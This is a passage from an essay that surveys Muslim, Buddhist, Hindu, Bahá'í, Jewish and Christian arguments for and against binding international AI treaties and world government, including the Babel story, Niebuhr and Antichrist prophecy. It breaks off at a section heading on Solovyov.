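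All these verses require a Muslim government to keep a treaty it has joined, but they do not address whether it should join. To decide that, a jurist would have to weigh the benefits and harms. The most relevant principle is the one Abdallah bin Bayyah used in his 2023 address, when he said that laws and regulators must set standards that prevent harm, and spoke of avoiding both "harm" and the "reciprocation of harm". The phrase comes from a saying of Muhammad that jurists made into a general maxim. They have used it to stop people from injuring their neighbours even by acts on their own land, and a jurist could extend it to a state that allows a dangerous AI system on its territory. Bin Bayyah added that the principle protects researchers from interference as long as their work harms nobody.

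The main Muslim text on AI governance comes from governments rather than jurists. In September 2024, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) and the Saudi government's data and AI authority launched the Riyadh Charter on AI ethics, which they presented as a global framework for developing AI in line with the values of the Islamic world (ICESCO, 2024). Fifty-three member states unanimously approved the charter at a council meeting in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). Its sponsors also sought religious support. In May 2025, ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, served as rapporteur of a session on AI's "Rulings, Controls, and Ethics", and ICESCO (2025) reported that he sees the charter as a moral compass.

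In December 2025, the Saudi authority and ICESCO (2025) agreed to put the charter into practice, aiming for a unified ethical framework across the fifty-three member states. The charter is closer to UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on AI ethics than to a treaty, because a vote in an organisation's council is not ratification.

Approval by fifty-three governments does not make the charter a religious ruling, and a Muslim in Jakarta or Dakar has no religious duty to agree with it. No outsider can enforce the charter against its sponsors. Saudi courts have given people long prison sentences for posts on social media, and the charter will not prevent a government from using AI to find more such posts. Here the lack of binding law leaves people less protected from authoritarian control.

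Governments of mainly Muslim countries have gone further on weapons than Muslim religious bodies. In 2013, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats made that decision, though, and no Muslim body with wide authority seems to have a position on a binding treaty for AI in general.

### Buddhism and Hinduism

The first of the five precepts that lay Buddhists undertake is to refrain from killing living beings. Buddhists also teach that everything arises from causes and conditions, so nothing exists independently. A harmful AI system has many causes, including the engineer, the investor, the user and the government that failed to act. This interdependence suggests a case for international rules, because one country's restraint will achieve little if the same system arrives from another.

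The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom applied the ethics of non-harm to AI in a 2021 essay for *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that because all sentient beings want to avoid pain, an ethical use of AI must aim to reduce suffering, and not just for its users. He concluded that facial recognition is acceptable only if someone can show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being. This test puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology, as does the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*.

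The Buddhist principle of non-harm does not settle what the rules for AI should be. The same facial recognition system can be used to find a lost child or a dissident. One Buddhist might want to ban it, another to require a warrant, and a third to leave the decision to each country, and all three could say they were reducing suffering. They disagree about what effects each rule would have, which the principle cannot resolve. Interdependence does not settle the matter either, because it gives a reason to cooperate but also a reason to expect that a rule imposed from far away will have unforeseen effects.

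In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), Peter Hershock, an American scholar of Buddhist philosophy, distinguishes problems, which have technical solutions because people agree on what they want, from predicaments, in which people's values conflict. He thinks AI presents a predicament. If he is right, nobody should expect a treaty text to follow from a principle, Buddhist or otherwise, and the ethical work is getting people with different values to reach an agreement they can keep.

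Soka Gakkai International, a large lay Buddhist movement, joined the World Council of Churches' plea against autonomous weapons. In his 2019 peace proposal, its long-time president, Daisaku Ikeda, urged negotiations on a legally binding ban. This call concerns only weapons and does not commit other Buddhists. Buddhists have no common position on a general AI treaty.

Buddhist scripture describes a world ruler favourably. In the early discourses, the "wheel-turning" king extends his rule to the sea without using a sword, and the local kings who submit to him go on governing as before. When one of his successors neglects the poor, theft and then murder spread through the kingdom. A Buddhist may therefore find universal authority less alarming than a Christian who expects the Antichrist. But peace in the story depends on the ruler's virtue, which critics of concentrated power refuse to rely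 on.

Hindus share the ideal of non-harm, or *ahimsa*, but have disagreed about its limits. In the Bhagavad Gita, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to fight a just war because it is his duty. Gandhi read the battle as a struggle within the soul. A Hindu who reads it literally could accept military AI under rules of just conduct, while one who follows Gandhi would more likely favor disarmament.

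The Sanskrit saying that "the world is one family" can support very different approaches to AI governance. India used it as the theme of its G20 presidency in 2023, and that year's summit declaration favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. An advocate of a halt treaty could quote the same saying to argue that people should not risk their family's lives without asking them.

The Indian philosopher and yogi Sri Aurobindo wrote *The Ideal of Human Unity* during the First World War. He expected humanity to unite politically but warned that a centralised world state would impose uniformity and weaken the life of its peoples. He preferred a free union of nations that kept their own character. His reasoning is close to the Catholic argument from subsidiarity, although he arrived at it independently. A Hindu who follows Aurobindo could therefore support a treaty among consenting states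 and oppose a world government.

No Hindu position on an AI treaty exists, but Hindu organisations have taken part in talks with the industry. *Plans for Global Roundtables Focus on Moral Boundaries of AI, Developing Covenant* describes a closed meeting in New York at which the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the New York Board of Rabbis and several churches met representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers hope to produce a "Faith-AI Covenant" between religious groups and companies and to monitor some of the results. The covenant would be another voluntary pledge, but monitoring would be an improvement on the Rome Call.

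### The Bahá'í case for a world commonwealth

Bahá'ís believe that humanity is passing from adolescence to maturity, and that political unity will be part of this change. Bahá'u'lláh, who founded the religion in nineteenth-century Iran, wrote to the rulers of his day urging them to make peace and keep only the arms they needed for internal order. He also called on them to unite against any ruler who attacked another, which would now be called collective security.

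Shoghi Effendi, who led the Bahá'ís from 1921 to 1957, turned these appeals into an outline of a constitution. In letters from 1931 and 1936, he described a world commonwealth with a legislature, an executive backed by an international force, and a court whose judgments would be final. States would give up the right to make war, some rights to tax, and all arms except those needed to keep order at home. The legislature would ultimately control the resources of all the member nations.

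He also said the commonwealth must protect the autonomy of its member states and the freedom of individuals. He rejected "excessive centralization" and any attempt at uniformity. He wanted the people of each country to elect its members of the world parliament and their government to confirm the choice. People would keep their national loyalties within a wider loyalty. In modern terms, he was proposing a federation, in which a central government handles some matters and the member states keep the rest.

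Shoghi Effendi's commonwealth goes well beyond anything the popes have asked for. It would have its own armed force and be stronger than any member, so opponents could reasonably call it a world state with a federal constitution. The global authority John XXIII proposed would not be allowed to take over the functions of states, and Francis seems to have wanted little more than a set of well-enforced treaties.

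The safeguards in the proposed Bahá'í world federation are real but incomplete. Elections, courts and a division of powers have kept many federations free, and Bahá'ís can point to large, diverse countries that would be hard to govern any other way. But people in those countries can usually emigrate if the safeguards fail, while nobody could emigrate from a world federation. A member state that had given up most of its arms could not easily secede either. Central control over everyone's resources is especially hard to reconcile with the autonomy of states, because a government that depends on the centre for money will find it difficult to refuse the centre's requests.

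Critics also worry about who would govern, because Shoghi Effendi foresaw a later stage in which some countries would become Bahá'í states. Bahá'ís answer that their religion forbids them to seek power by force or through party politics, and that a country could become a Bahá'í state only with the free consent of its people. They also expect a spiritual change in humanity to accompany the political one, and people who do not share that expectation have less reason to trust the institutions.

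Bahá'í statements on AI are much more cautious than those on world order. *Reflections of Our Values*, a Baha'i International Community (BIC) paper for a UN commission on social development, discusses digital technology as part of humanity's passage to maturity and notes that people without access to it have become more isolated. The BIC then held an event on the paper's themes. According to the BIC's article *BIC event explores relationships between digital technologies and just societies*, several speakers wanted stronger global coordination and governance. The one it quotes, Yu Ping Chan, was a UN official and not speaking for the Bahá'ís.

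In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, the Bahá'í engineer Aghdasi says that the teachings address AI "at the level of the principle" and that governing bodies are poorly equipped to legislate on it. In August 2026, the Bahá'í World News Service's *Fostering family life alongside the emergence of AI* reported on a discussion in Abu Dhabi about what families can give that a machine offering advice cannot. A Bahá'í who wanted a binding AI treaty would have little trouble justifying it from scripture, but the community's institutions do not appear to have asked for one.

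### Interfaith appeals on AI and nuclear weapons

Religious groups have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, and some now connect that work with AI. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*, which participants at Hiroshima issued alongside the Rome Call in 2024, warns of "a real danger" that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to the judgment of AI. It asks the United Nations and the countries concerned to act quickly, and it calls for the total abolition of nuclear weapons. It bases its position on the Golden Rule, not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself, which the Swiss theologian Hans Küng made central to his proposed global ethic.

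A case in which a human did intervene illustrates the danger. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An AI system might have judged as well or better, but one trained to treat such signals as reliable could have passed on the warning within seconds, leaving Petrov's superiors almost no time to doubt it.

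Most interfaith appeals on nuclear weapons still barely mention AI. In April 2026, 109 organisations, including Soka Gakkai International, the World Council of Churches and the Quaker United Nations Office, endorsed a statement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Joint Interfaith Statement on the Occasion of the 11th Review Conference* (2026). They asked for verifiable reductions and a moratorium on new warheads, but did not mention AI. The conference ended in May without a consensus document, as *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) reports. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February.

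About 70 religious organisations signed another appeal, "Choose Life", for a conference that opened on 30 November on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Catholic Culture's *Catholic organizations, religious orders sign interfaith appeal against nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which they blame "destabilizing technologies", among other things, for a more dangerous world. Their priorities concerned nuclear weapons, such as rejecting deterrence and helping survivors, according to the Uniting Church in Australia's *UCA joins interfaith call for a world free of nuclear weapons* (2026).

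The clearest request for a binding treaty came from a gathering that was only partly religious. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, former heads of government, scientists and religious leaders met at the papal gardens in Castel Gandolfo and adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) notes that the organisers presented the meeting as an outgrowth of Leo XIV's encyclical. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that the participants asked for an international treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. They also called for global AI governance, according to IPS (2026). The religious leaders took part as individuals.

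"Reckless" would need a definition. Almost everyone agrees that a machine should not decide to launch. Presidents Biden and Xi said in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, though they did not put it in a treaty. AI that sorts satellite images or suggests targets is harder to classify, because it can influence the decision without making it. Verification would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but no nuclear power is likely to show a rival the software in its command system, and a government could change that software the day after an inspection.

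Such a treaty would nevertheless raise few of the fears that a halt treaty does. It would restrict how a handful of governments use their most destructive weapons, and nobody would need to inspect private laboratories or register ordinary users of AI. A believer who distrusts world government could support it without contradiction.

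## The Tower of Babel and the case for divided power

Supporters and opponents of global AI rules both appeal to the story of the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11:1–9. In the story, everyone speaks the same language. The people settle on a plain in Shinar, in what is now southern Iraq, where they bake bricks and start building a city with a tower meant to reach the sky. They want to make a name for themselves and fear that they will otherwise scatter across the earth. God comes down to look and remarks that they are one people with one language and that now "nothing will be withheld from them" (AlHaTorah translation). He then confuses their speech and scatters them, and they stop building.

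The narrator does not explain what the builders did wrong. God mentions their unity and their growing abilities together, so a reader can blame either. Leo XIV looks mainly at what they built and why, and finds a warning about technological power, while opponents of world government see a warning about political unity in the fact that the builders were a single people. The ending gives some support to each side. God leaves the builders their bricks and takes away their common language, which suggests that unity was the problem. But work also stops for everyone at once, which is what advocates of a halt treaty want.

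### Leo's Babel and Nehemiah's wall

Leo uses the Babel story in paragraphs 7–10 of *Magnifica Humanitas* and returns to it in paragraph 185. For him, Babel represents a uniform technological power that has no room for the people it is supposed to serve. According to Del Brocco's *In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world* (2026), he sees in the story the limits of any grand effort that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency". A rabbinic legend on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, makes the same point. If a labourer fell from the tower and died, nobody paid attention, but if a brick fell, the builders sat down and wept because they would have to wait for another.

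An essay on Contending Modernities, a research blog at the University of Notre Dame, interprets the encyclical as an attack on the alliance between Silicon Valley and the Trump administration. The essay is openly partisan, but it draws attention to paragraph 95, where Leo warns that a few large companies, rather than states, now control platforms, data and computing power, and that such power tends to "evade public oversight".

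Leo contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem under Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC. In the Book of Nehemiah, priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and merchants each repair a stretch of the ruined city wall, some of them opposite their own houses, and they finish in 52 days. Each is responsible for their own part of the shared project, much as subsidiarity requires.

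The image suits an AI treaty well, perhaps better than Leo intended. A wall protects a city only if it has no gaps, so one careless family could undo everyone else's work. Each state that agreed to limit dangerous AI would likewise be responsible for its own laboratories and exposed to the negligence of the others. The states would also want someone to inspect all the laboratories, as Nehemiah inspected the wall at night before the work began.

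Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, objects that Leo treats Babel and Nehemiah as moral opposites although the biblical traditions "resist such neat binaries". The Book of Nehemiah supports her objection. Nehemiah governed Jerusalem for an emperor, who gave him timber and letters of passage, so the shared rebuilding had imperial backing. When he later found that men of Judah had married foreign women and that half of their children could not speak the language of Judah, he cursed the men, beat some of them and pulled out their hair (Nehemiah 13:23–25). He was now insisting on one people and one language himself. Catholics can learn from Leo's contrast what to hope for, but they cannot use it to judge whether an international body is a Babel or a Jerusalem.

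### Babel as enforced conformity

Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin (1816–93), known as the Netziv, headed a famous Talmudic academy at Volozhin in the Russian Empire. He noticed that the narrator says the builders had "the same words" but never reports what those words were. He concluded that their content did not matter, and that God was distressed because everyone thought the same thing.

In Sefaria's *Haamek Davar on Genesis.11.4*, the Netziv asks how the builders kept their opinions identical when people's opinions naturally differ. He answers that they let nobody leave, because they feared anyone who moved away would start to think differently. The tower was a watchtower from which they could see all their settlements. Officials punished those who crossed the boundary, and the builders burned dissenters, as they tried to burn Abraham in a well-known legend. The Netziv thought there would still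 be other towns, subject to the city with the tower.

The Netziv's nineteenth-century commentary describes Babel as something like a modern police state, with a single permitted opinion, surveillance, punishment for dissent and a ban on leaving. An agreement to count chips in data centres has none of these features except a limited kind of surveillance. A treaty is therefore not a Babel, on his reading, merely because many nations join it, though he would surely want to know who does the monitoring and what else they can see.

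Shai Held's *The Babel story is about the dangers of uniformity* (2017) builds on the Netziv and adds that the scattering was hardly a punishment. God had already told human beings to fill the earth, so the builders feared what he wanted for them. Held also points out that nobody in the story has a name, although long lists of names come right before and after it.

Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, thought the tower's builders were an empire. In an essay from The Rabbi Sacks Legacy, he notes that Genesis 10 already describes many nations, each with its own language, so he reads the "one language" of Genesis 11 as imposed by conquerors. In an inscription, the Assyrian king Sargon II boasted of making peoples of "strange tongues" accept "a single voice". On this view, God restored the variety of languages at Babel rather than inventing it. Such inscriptions show that empires of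 this kind existed, but not that the narrator had them in mind, and many readers instead think chapter 10 describes the nations as they were after Babel.

Sacks pairs Babel with the earlier story of the Flood. Before the Flood, the earth was full of violence because no law restrained anyone. He compares this to the "state of nature" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a war of every man against every man. Babel was the opposite failure, in which the group crushed the individual.

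A treaty supporter can also use this pairing to argue that states racing to build AI with no law between them are closer to the Flood than to Babel. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators pointing their weapons at one another. But he thought this less miserable than anarchy among individuals, because each king protected his subjects' livelihood, and he did not conclude that the kings needed a ruler over them. His reasoning is weaker if a state can no longer protect its people from an AI system in another country.

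Sacks did not regard the United Nations as a Babel. He spoke there to 2,000 religious leaders in August 2000 and was delighted to find seventy traditions represented, the traditional number of nations in Genesis 10. Jewish Journal's *Before Solving the World's Problems* is much more critical, saying that dictators have commandeered the UN and that uniting the world "didn't improve it much". That complaint may be fair to the UN, but it fits a Babel poorly, because dictators have influence there as a result of their states remaining sovereign and nobody making them conform.

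Bahya ben Asher, writing in Spain around 1300, offered a reading more useful to opponents of AI treaties than any of these. He thought the builders feared that God, having promised not to flood the world again, would destroy it by fire, and that they used advanced knowledge to protect themselves. On his account, people united because they feared a catastrophe, and opponents say treaty campaigners are doing the same. But Bahya's builders were trying to escape God's judgment, while AI safety testing is meant to prevent a disaster caused by humans.

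### Kuyper on uniformity

On 22 April 1869 Abraham Kuyper, a young Calvinist pastor who later became prime minister of the Netherlands, gave an address in Amsterdam called *Eenvormigheid, de vloek van het moderne leven* ("Uniformity, the Curse of Modern Life"). *Neo-Calvinism and the French Revolution* (Eglinton and Harinck, 2014) relates that he distinguished unity, which holds different things together, from uniformity, which removes their differences. Kuyper believed God was leading creation towards unity. He thought sin could create nothing of its own, so it copied God's unity and produced uniformity as a counterfeit.

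Kuyper traced the counterfeit from Babel through the ancient empires to Napoleon, and also found it in straight boulevards, fashion and the loss of local languages. Some of this sounds like a young man's dislike of modern life, but he was right that France's revolutionaries had attacked regional languages. A 1794 report declared that "Federalism and superstition speak Breton" and that a free people must have one language.

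In his later work *Common Grace*, Kuyper compared humanity to seed. According to Patheos' *Common Grace, 1.41-42*, he wrote that God scatters the seed over a wide field, where it grows, while the builders of Babel would have locked it in a cellar to rot. He did not expect the differences between peoples to disappear even in heaven. Mouw (2020), in *The Boundaries of Our Habitation*, notes that Kuyper appealed to Pentecost, when the Holy Spirit let each listener hear the apostles in his own language rather than restoring a single one.

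Some of Kuyper's followers draw a directly political conclusion from Babel. The author of a passage on Bible Portal, apparently Kuyper's younger colleague Herman Bavinck, writes that God shattered "the world-state" there to make room for his own kingdom. People can become one again only through an inward renewal by the Holy Spirit, and any "external, mechanical rallying" around a new tower will fail. The author sees political unity itself as the fault, so even a well-meaning world state would repeat it.

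Mouw admires Kuyper but does not extend the objection to every shared institution. He finds nothing inherently unbiblical in nations forming alliances with wider legal and political authority. A distant authority can protect a small people from a powerful neighbour. In Mouw's example, the British vote on leaving the European Union, many Scottish and Northern Irish voters wanted to stay because they feared absorption into England more than they feared Brussels.

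Defenders of apartheid in South Africa borrowed Kuyper's language about God-given differences, and in 1974 the white Dutch Reformed Church cited Babel in a report defending the separate development of peoples. Keeping peoples apart did not make anyone there freer, and joint pressure from foreign governments helped end apartheid.

### Sphere sovereignty

Kuyper's lasting contribution to the argument for divided power is sphere sovereignty, which he set out in 1880 when he opened the Free University in Amsterdam. He held that family, church, science and state each receive their authority from God, and that none may absorb the others. Christianity Today notes that he feared a society under a single church as well as an all-powerful state. He thought the spheres interact, and compared them to cogwheels that engage one another in a passage quoted by the Acton Institute.

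Subsidiarity sorts tasks between higher and lower levels, whereas sphere sovereignty separates kinds of authority. A Catholic might ask whether a town or a national government should run a school. A follower of Kuyper would first ask whether government should run it at all, since parents and teachers have an authority that the state did not give them.

An opponent of a halt treaty could argue from this that science is its own sphere, and that governments should not tell researchers what they may discover. But Kuyper gave the state two duties that weaken this argument: to keep each sphere within its bounds, and to protect weak people from strong ones inside a sphere. An experiment that could harm millions of people outside the laboratory is not only a matter for scientists. Kuyper would probably worry at least as much about an AI company that became teacher, newspaper, doctor and confessor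 to the same person, because it would have absorbed several spheres without holding political office.

### Why sinful people need someone outside

The strongest religious case against a world state starts from the Christian doctrine that all people tend to put themselves first and to deceive themselves about it. It does not depend on Babel or prophecy. Holding office does not remove these tendencies, and a ruler has more opportunities to do harm than a private person, and usually more flatterers. So nobody should hold power that others cannot check. Jews can reach the same conclusion from Deuteronomy 17, which forbids the king to accumulate horses, wives or silver and requires him to keep a copy of the law beside him.

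Courts, parliaments and newspapers check a ruler from inside a country, but they can all fail together, as they did in Germany in 1933. Neighbouring countries may then still take in refugees, print forbidden books or, at worst, go to war. The English Puritans who later sailed on the *Mayflower*, for example, had first fled to Holland. Under a world state, there would be no other country to flee to. A bad world government might also last indefinitely, rather than the generation a bad national one may last, so even a small chance of one is serious. Founders of good character would not remove this risk, because they will not choose all their successors.

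An unpopular idea also has more chances to win support when there are many governments. Sinai Temple's *The Lesson of the Tower* borrows an example from the historian Jared Diamond. After Portugal refused to pay for his voyage, Columbus went to Spain, but in a single empire the first refusal would have been final.

The example is less reassuring from the Caribbean side, since the people of Hispaniola had no say in whether Columbus sailed and were nearly all dead within a few decades. Having many possible sponsors is a great advantage when a project is valuable and its risks fall on those who choose it, but when the project could harm everyone, the most reckless sponsor decides for all the others.

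Sin is also one of the oldest Christian arguments for government. Kuyper compared the state to a stick that holds up a weak plant, and thought people needed it only because of the fall. In the mid-twentieth-century essay *World Government vs. World Community*, Fagley (2021) extended this reasoning to international life. He recalled that Paul, in Romans 13, stressed both obedience to authorities who restrain evil and love of one's neighbour, and he reported that church leaders had made world government one of their long-term goals. If sinful individuals need a common authority, sinful governments may need one too.

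### Niebuhr's "The Illusion of World Government"

During the Second World War, Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who took human sin very seriously, criticised both the idealists who wanted a single global government and the realists who doubted that it was possible (Niebuhr, 1942). The idealists gained many followers after Hiroshima, and Niebuhr replied to them in "The Illusion of World Government", which *Foreign Affairs* published in April 1949.

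Niebuhr argued that people cannot create a government simply by drawing up a constitution, although a conqueror can impose one. He also argued that a government can do only a little to bind a community together. In his view, most people obey the law because they already belong to a community that broadly agrees on what is just. The police can deal with the few who disobey, but they cannot hold together a population that shares nothing else. He did not see the American states as an exception, because they had fought a war together before they wrote their constitution.

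The point goes back to Augustine, who defined a people by what its members love in common. Law & Liberty describes how the French Catholic philosopher Étienne Gilson drew on Augustine during the Cold War. Gilson was more hopeful about a universal society than Niebuhr was about world government, but he too knew it would need a union of minds and hearts, which the Soviet Union and the United States plainly lacked.

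Niebuhr thought the forces that might bring the world together were all weak. He believed trade and a sense of moral obligation to humanity helped somewhat, but he was especially doubtful about fear. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, he wrote, but there was no example in history of peoples forming a community because they feared one another.

AI might belong in either category. If Americans and Chinese each fear a superintelligence in the other's hands, Niebuhr's doubt applies in full. If both governments came to believe that nobody could control such a system, they would have something closer to a common enemy. The prospects of a halt treaty may therefore depend on which fear prevails in the two governments.

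His second claim is probably too strong. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, but in 1951, two years after the essay appeared, France and West Germany joined four other countries in putting their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Working within shared institutions helped make the former enemies partners. Niebuhr could reply that they also feared the Soviet Union and had American protection. Even so, the case supports Fagley's view that government and community can grow together if the institutions start small.

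Niebuhr's realism also tempts people to notice everyone's sin except their own country's. Lovin observes in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* that by the beginning of 1955 people could discuss the world federalists' constitutional questions in terms of their effect on American prestige.

### From a world state to a treaty

Niebuhr's argument hardly applies to a treaty between states that remain sovereign, because such states do not need to love the same things. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though still adversaries, agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and there was no world government to stop it. By then, the treaty had removed more than 2,600 missiles.

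Anyone who uses both arguments also has to reconcile Niebuhr's claim that a world body would be too weak to govern with the claim, in the argument from sin, that it would be too strong to resist. The two are compatible only if states set up a weak body, a crisis exposes its weakness, and a powerful country or alliance then imposes the missing authority by force. Niebuhr's exception for conquerors allows for this. But the danger would then come mainly from the conqueror, who might have acted even without a treaty.

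A halt treaty comes closer to what opponents fear, because it would work only if developers had no other country in which to continue. Still, the treaty would deny refuge only to the project. A scientist who could not build a superintelligence anywhere could still emigrate, publish and denounce the treaty. Britain's nineteenth-century treaties allowing naval officers to search foreign ships for slaves also left slave traders with fewer refuges, and few people now regret that.

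The same history gives opponents their best reply. Britain bombarded Lagos in 1851, citing the slave trade, and annexed it ten years later. Its policing of one evil had grown into rule over the people who lived there. Opponents can add that because AI has so many uses, governments will find it harder than the navy did to confine their control to one forbidden project.

Treaty supporters can answer from the doctrine of sin itself. Two governments that inspect each other's laboratories do so because neither trusts the other. Each gains a check on its rival and keeps its own army, courts and borders. Without an agreement, each has to rely on the virtue or competence of foreign officials and executives whom it cannot observe. This reply works only for a treaty that states can leave and that no single party controls, not for a permanent authority with its own forces.

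### Whether a few AI companies are just as dangerous

Anyone who opposes a world state because sinful officials would run it should also distrust a handful of dominant AI companies, since their executives are just as sinful. In the Netziv's reading of Babel, the builders needed guards to keep everyone's words the same, but people who ask the same two or three companies' AI systems about everything might come to use the same words voluntarily.

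For now, though, a large company is much less dangerous than a world state would be. It has no police or prisons, its customers can go to a competitor, and a court can order it to stop. Those limits would disappear if a company built a system powerful enough to defy governments. They would also weaken if companies and governments depended on each other too much for either to restrain the other. Contending Modernities names Palantir and Anthropic as the main companies behind American targeting in the Iran war, and a government may hesitate to discipline suppliers it needs in battle.

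Opponents of a treaty have a good answer, which is to divide the companies as well. National governments can enforce competition law, stop mergers and make it easy for customers to leave. A global licensing system might instead protect the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork, and bring them closer to the officials who license them.

Treaty supporters can reply that competition already makes laboratories hurry, and that a government will be slow to restrain its own companies while a rival's companies continue. Power can also be divided without giving more people the same dangerous technology. Few people would feel safer if all 193 members of the United Nations had nuclear weapons. If one superintelligence could do irreparable harm, ten companies owning one each would mean ten chances of disaster. A believer who trusts none of the possible owners has good reason to want nobody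 to build superintelligence, but would still have to trust someone to enforce the ban.

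## The belief that the Antichrist will rule by promising peace

The argument from human sin counts against any world ruler, but many Christians also expect a particular one, the Antichrist, who will win people over by promising peace and then demand their worship. To Christians who expect him, a body that offers safety from a global danger is suspect partly because it offers safety. Christians assembled this picture of the Antichrist from separate biblical passages.

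### The biblical texts

The word "antichrist" occurs only in the first two letters of John. In 1 John 2:18, the writer reminds his readers that they have heard antichrist is coming, and adds that many antichrists have already come. He means former members of their own community. He accuses them of denying that Jesus is the Christ, but does not describe any of them as a ruler.

2 Thessalonians 2 describes an individual, the "man of lawlessness", who will exalt himself over every god, sit in God's temple and claim to be God. He will deceive people with false miracles until Jesus destroys him. For now, an unnamed restrainer, the katechon, holds him back. In this passage, he does not rule an empire or offer peace.

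The promise of peace comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns that sudden destruction will come while people are saying "peace and safety". The speakers are people who feel secure, and Paul does not mention a deceiver. Many scholars think he was echoing the Roman emperors, who advertised peace and security as benefits of their rule. If so, he distrusted Roman propaganda. But he tells his readers only to stay awake and sober, and in verse 13 he asks them to live at peace with one another.

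The idea of a world ruler comes from Revelation 13, in which a beast with seven heads rises from the sea. A dragon, who represents the devil, gives it authority over every people and nation. A second beast makes everyone worship the first and bars anyone without the first beast's mark from buying or selling. Of these passages, this one comes closest to the fear that a government could use a worldwide register of AI users to shut people out of ordinary life. But the beast makes war on believers, and people obey it because nobody can fight it, not because it promises peace.

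The Lamp's *Is Donald Trump Antichrist?* relates that Christians were combining these passages by the second century. Irenaeus, a bishop of Lyon writing around 180, identified the man of lawlessness with the beast and with a boastful king in the Book of Daniel. The King James translators later strengthened the link with peace by writing that one of Daniel's kings "by peace shall destroy many" (8:25). Most modern translators instead write that he strikes people who feel secure or have no warning.

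Combining these verses may still be right, since Christians have assembled other doctrines from scattered verses, including their picture of the devil. But calling "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan relies on a later interpretation of Paul, who does not connect the phrase with any such person.

### Many antichrists and many suspects

Other readers interpret the passages separately. Many biblical scholars think the beast in Revelation stands for the Roman Empire, which John's readers already knew, and especially for Nero, who persecuted Christians in the 60s. Hebrew letters double as numerals, and those of "Neron Caesar" add up to 666, the number of the beast. Without the final "n", which Latin speakers left out, they add up to 616, and some early manuscripts have that number instead.

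In his sermons on 1 John, Augustine told his congregation that people can deny Christ by how they live, so each of them should ask whether he was an antichrist himself. A believer who accepts this reading will worry about officials who lie or oppress people, but has no reason to expect the worst of them to work at a world body.

Christians who expect the Antichrist to be an individual have named many candidates. The Lamp lists Attila the Hun, Muhammad, the emperor Frederick II and Napoleon, while Luther and Calvin applied the title to the papacy. The Lamp's own candidate is Donald Trump, who posted an image of himself as Jesus healing a man. Trump deleted the image and said it showed him as a doctor. The world did not end with any of the earlier candidates. Some Christians call them forerunners of the final Antichrist. That may be true, but it means no failed identification can count against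 the method.

John Henry Newman, the English theologian who later became a cardinal, expected the Antichrist to tempt people with political benefits. In lectures published in 1838, which The Lamp quotes, he imagined the offer: "He promises you trade and wealth; he promises you a remission of taxes". The offer also includes civil liberty. Opponents of AI regulation promise liberty and wealth at least as often as treaty campaigners do, so Newman's warning applies to both groups.

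### Dispensationalism and the seven-year treaty

The version most Americans know comes from dispensationalism, a school of interpretation that John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher, developed in the 1830s. He divided history into periods, or dispensations, in which God deals with people in different ways. He also held that God's promises to Israel concern the Jewish people, not the Church, and will come true literally.

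Darby's followers derive their expectation of a world ruler from a calculation based on Daniel 9, where an angel announces seventy "weeks". They read these as weeks of years and place the first sixty-nine before the death of Jesus. They believe God then paused the count, so the last seven years are still to come. They expect Christ first to take believers up to heaven, an event called the rapture. A ruler will then make a seven-year covenant with "many", which they interpret as a peace treaty with Israel, and will break it halfway through. In Revelation 13 the beast has authority for 42 months, which matches the remaining three and a half years.

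This reading does link the Antichrist to a treaty, but it is easy to dispute. It depends on a pause after the sixty-ninth week, which Daniel's angel does not mention. Most academic scholars think the passage concerns Antiochus IV, the king who stopped the Temple sacrifices in 167 BC. Some older Christian interpreters thought the one who confirms the covenant was Christ.

Millions of people learned the scheme from the footnotes in Cyrus Scofield's 1909 annotated Bible, and later from popular books. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Hal Lindsey expected the Antichrist to lead a ten-nation confederacy growing out of the European Common Market. Greece became the tenth member in 1981, but the European Union now has 27. In the *Left Behind* novels, which Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins began publishing in 1995, a charming Romanian politician takes over the United Nations, persuades countries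 to disarm and turns the organisation into a world government.

A dispensationalist who wants to oppose an AI treaty because of this prophecy has two difficulties. The prophecy describes a covenant with Israel, which an agreement between Washington and Beijing about data centres does not resemble. And if God has fixed the Antichrist's reign in advance, voters cannot prevent it by rejecting a treaty. Darby himself thought Christians should keep out of politics. Dispensationalism can justify refusing to serve a world ruler, but it gives a weaker reason to campaign against a particular institution today.

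Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran and most Reformed churches do not teach dispensationalism. Some evangelicals reject it too, and in *Left Behind*, Golden blames "end times heresies" for weakening evangelical action on climate change.

### Solovyov's humanitarian emperor

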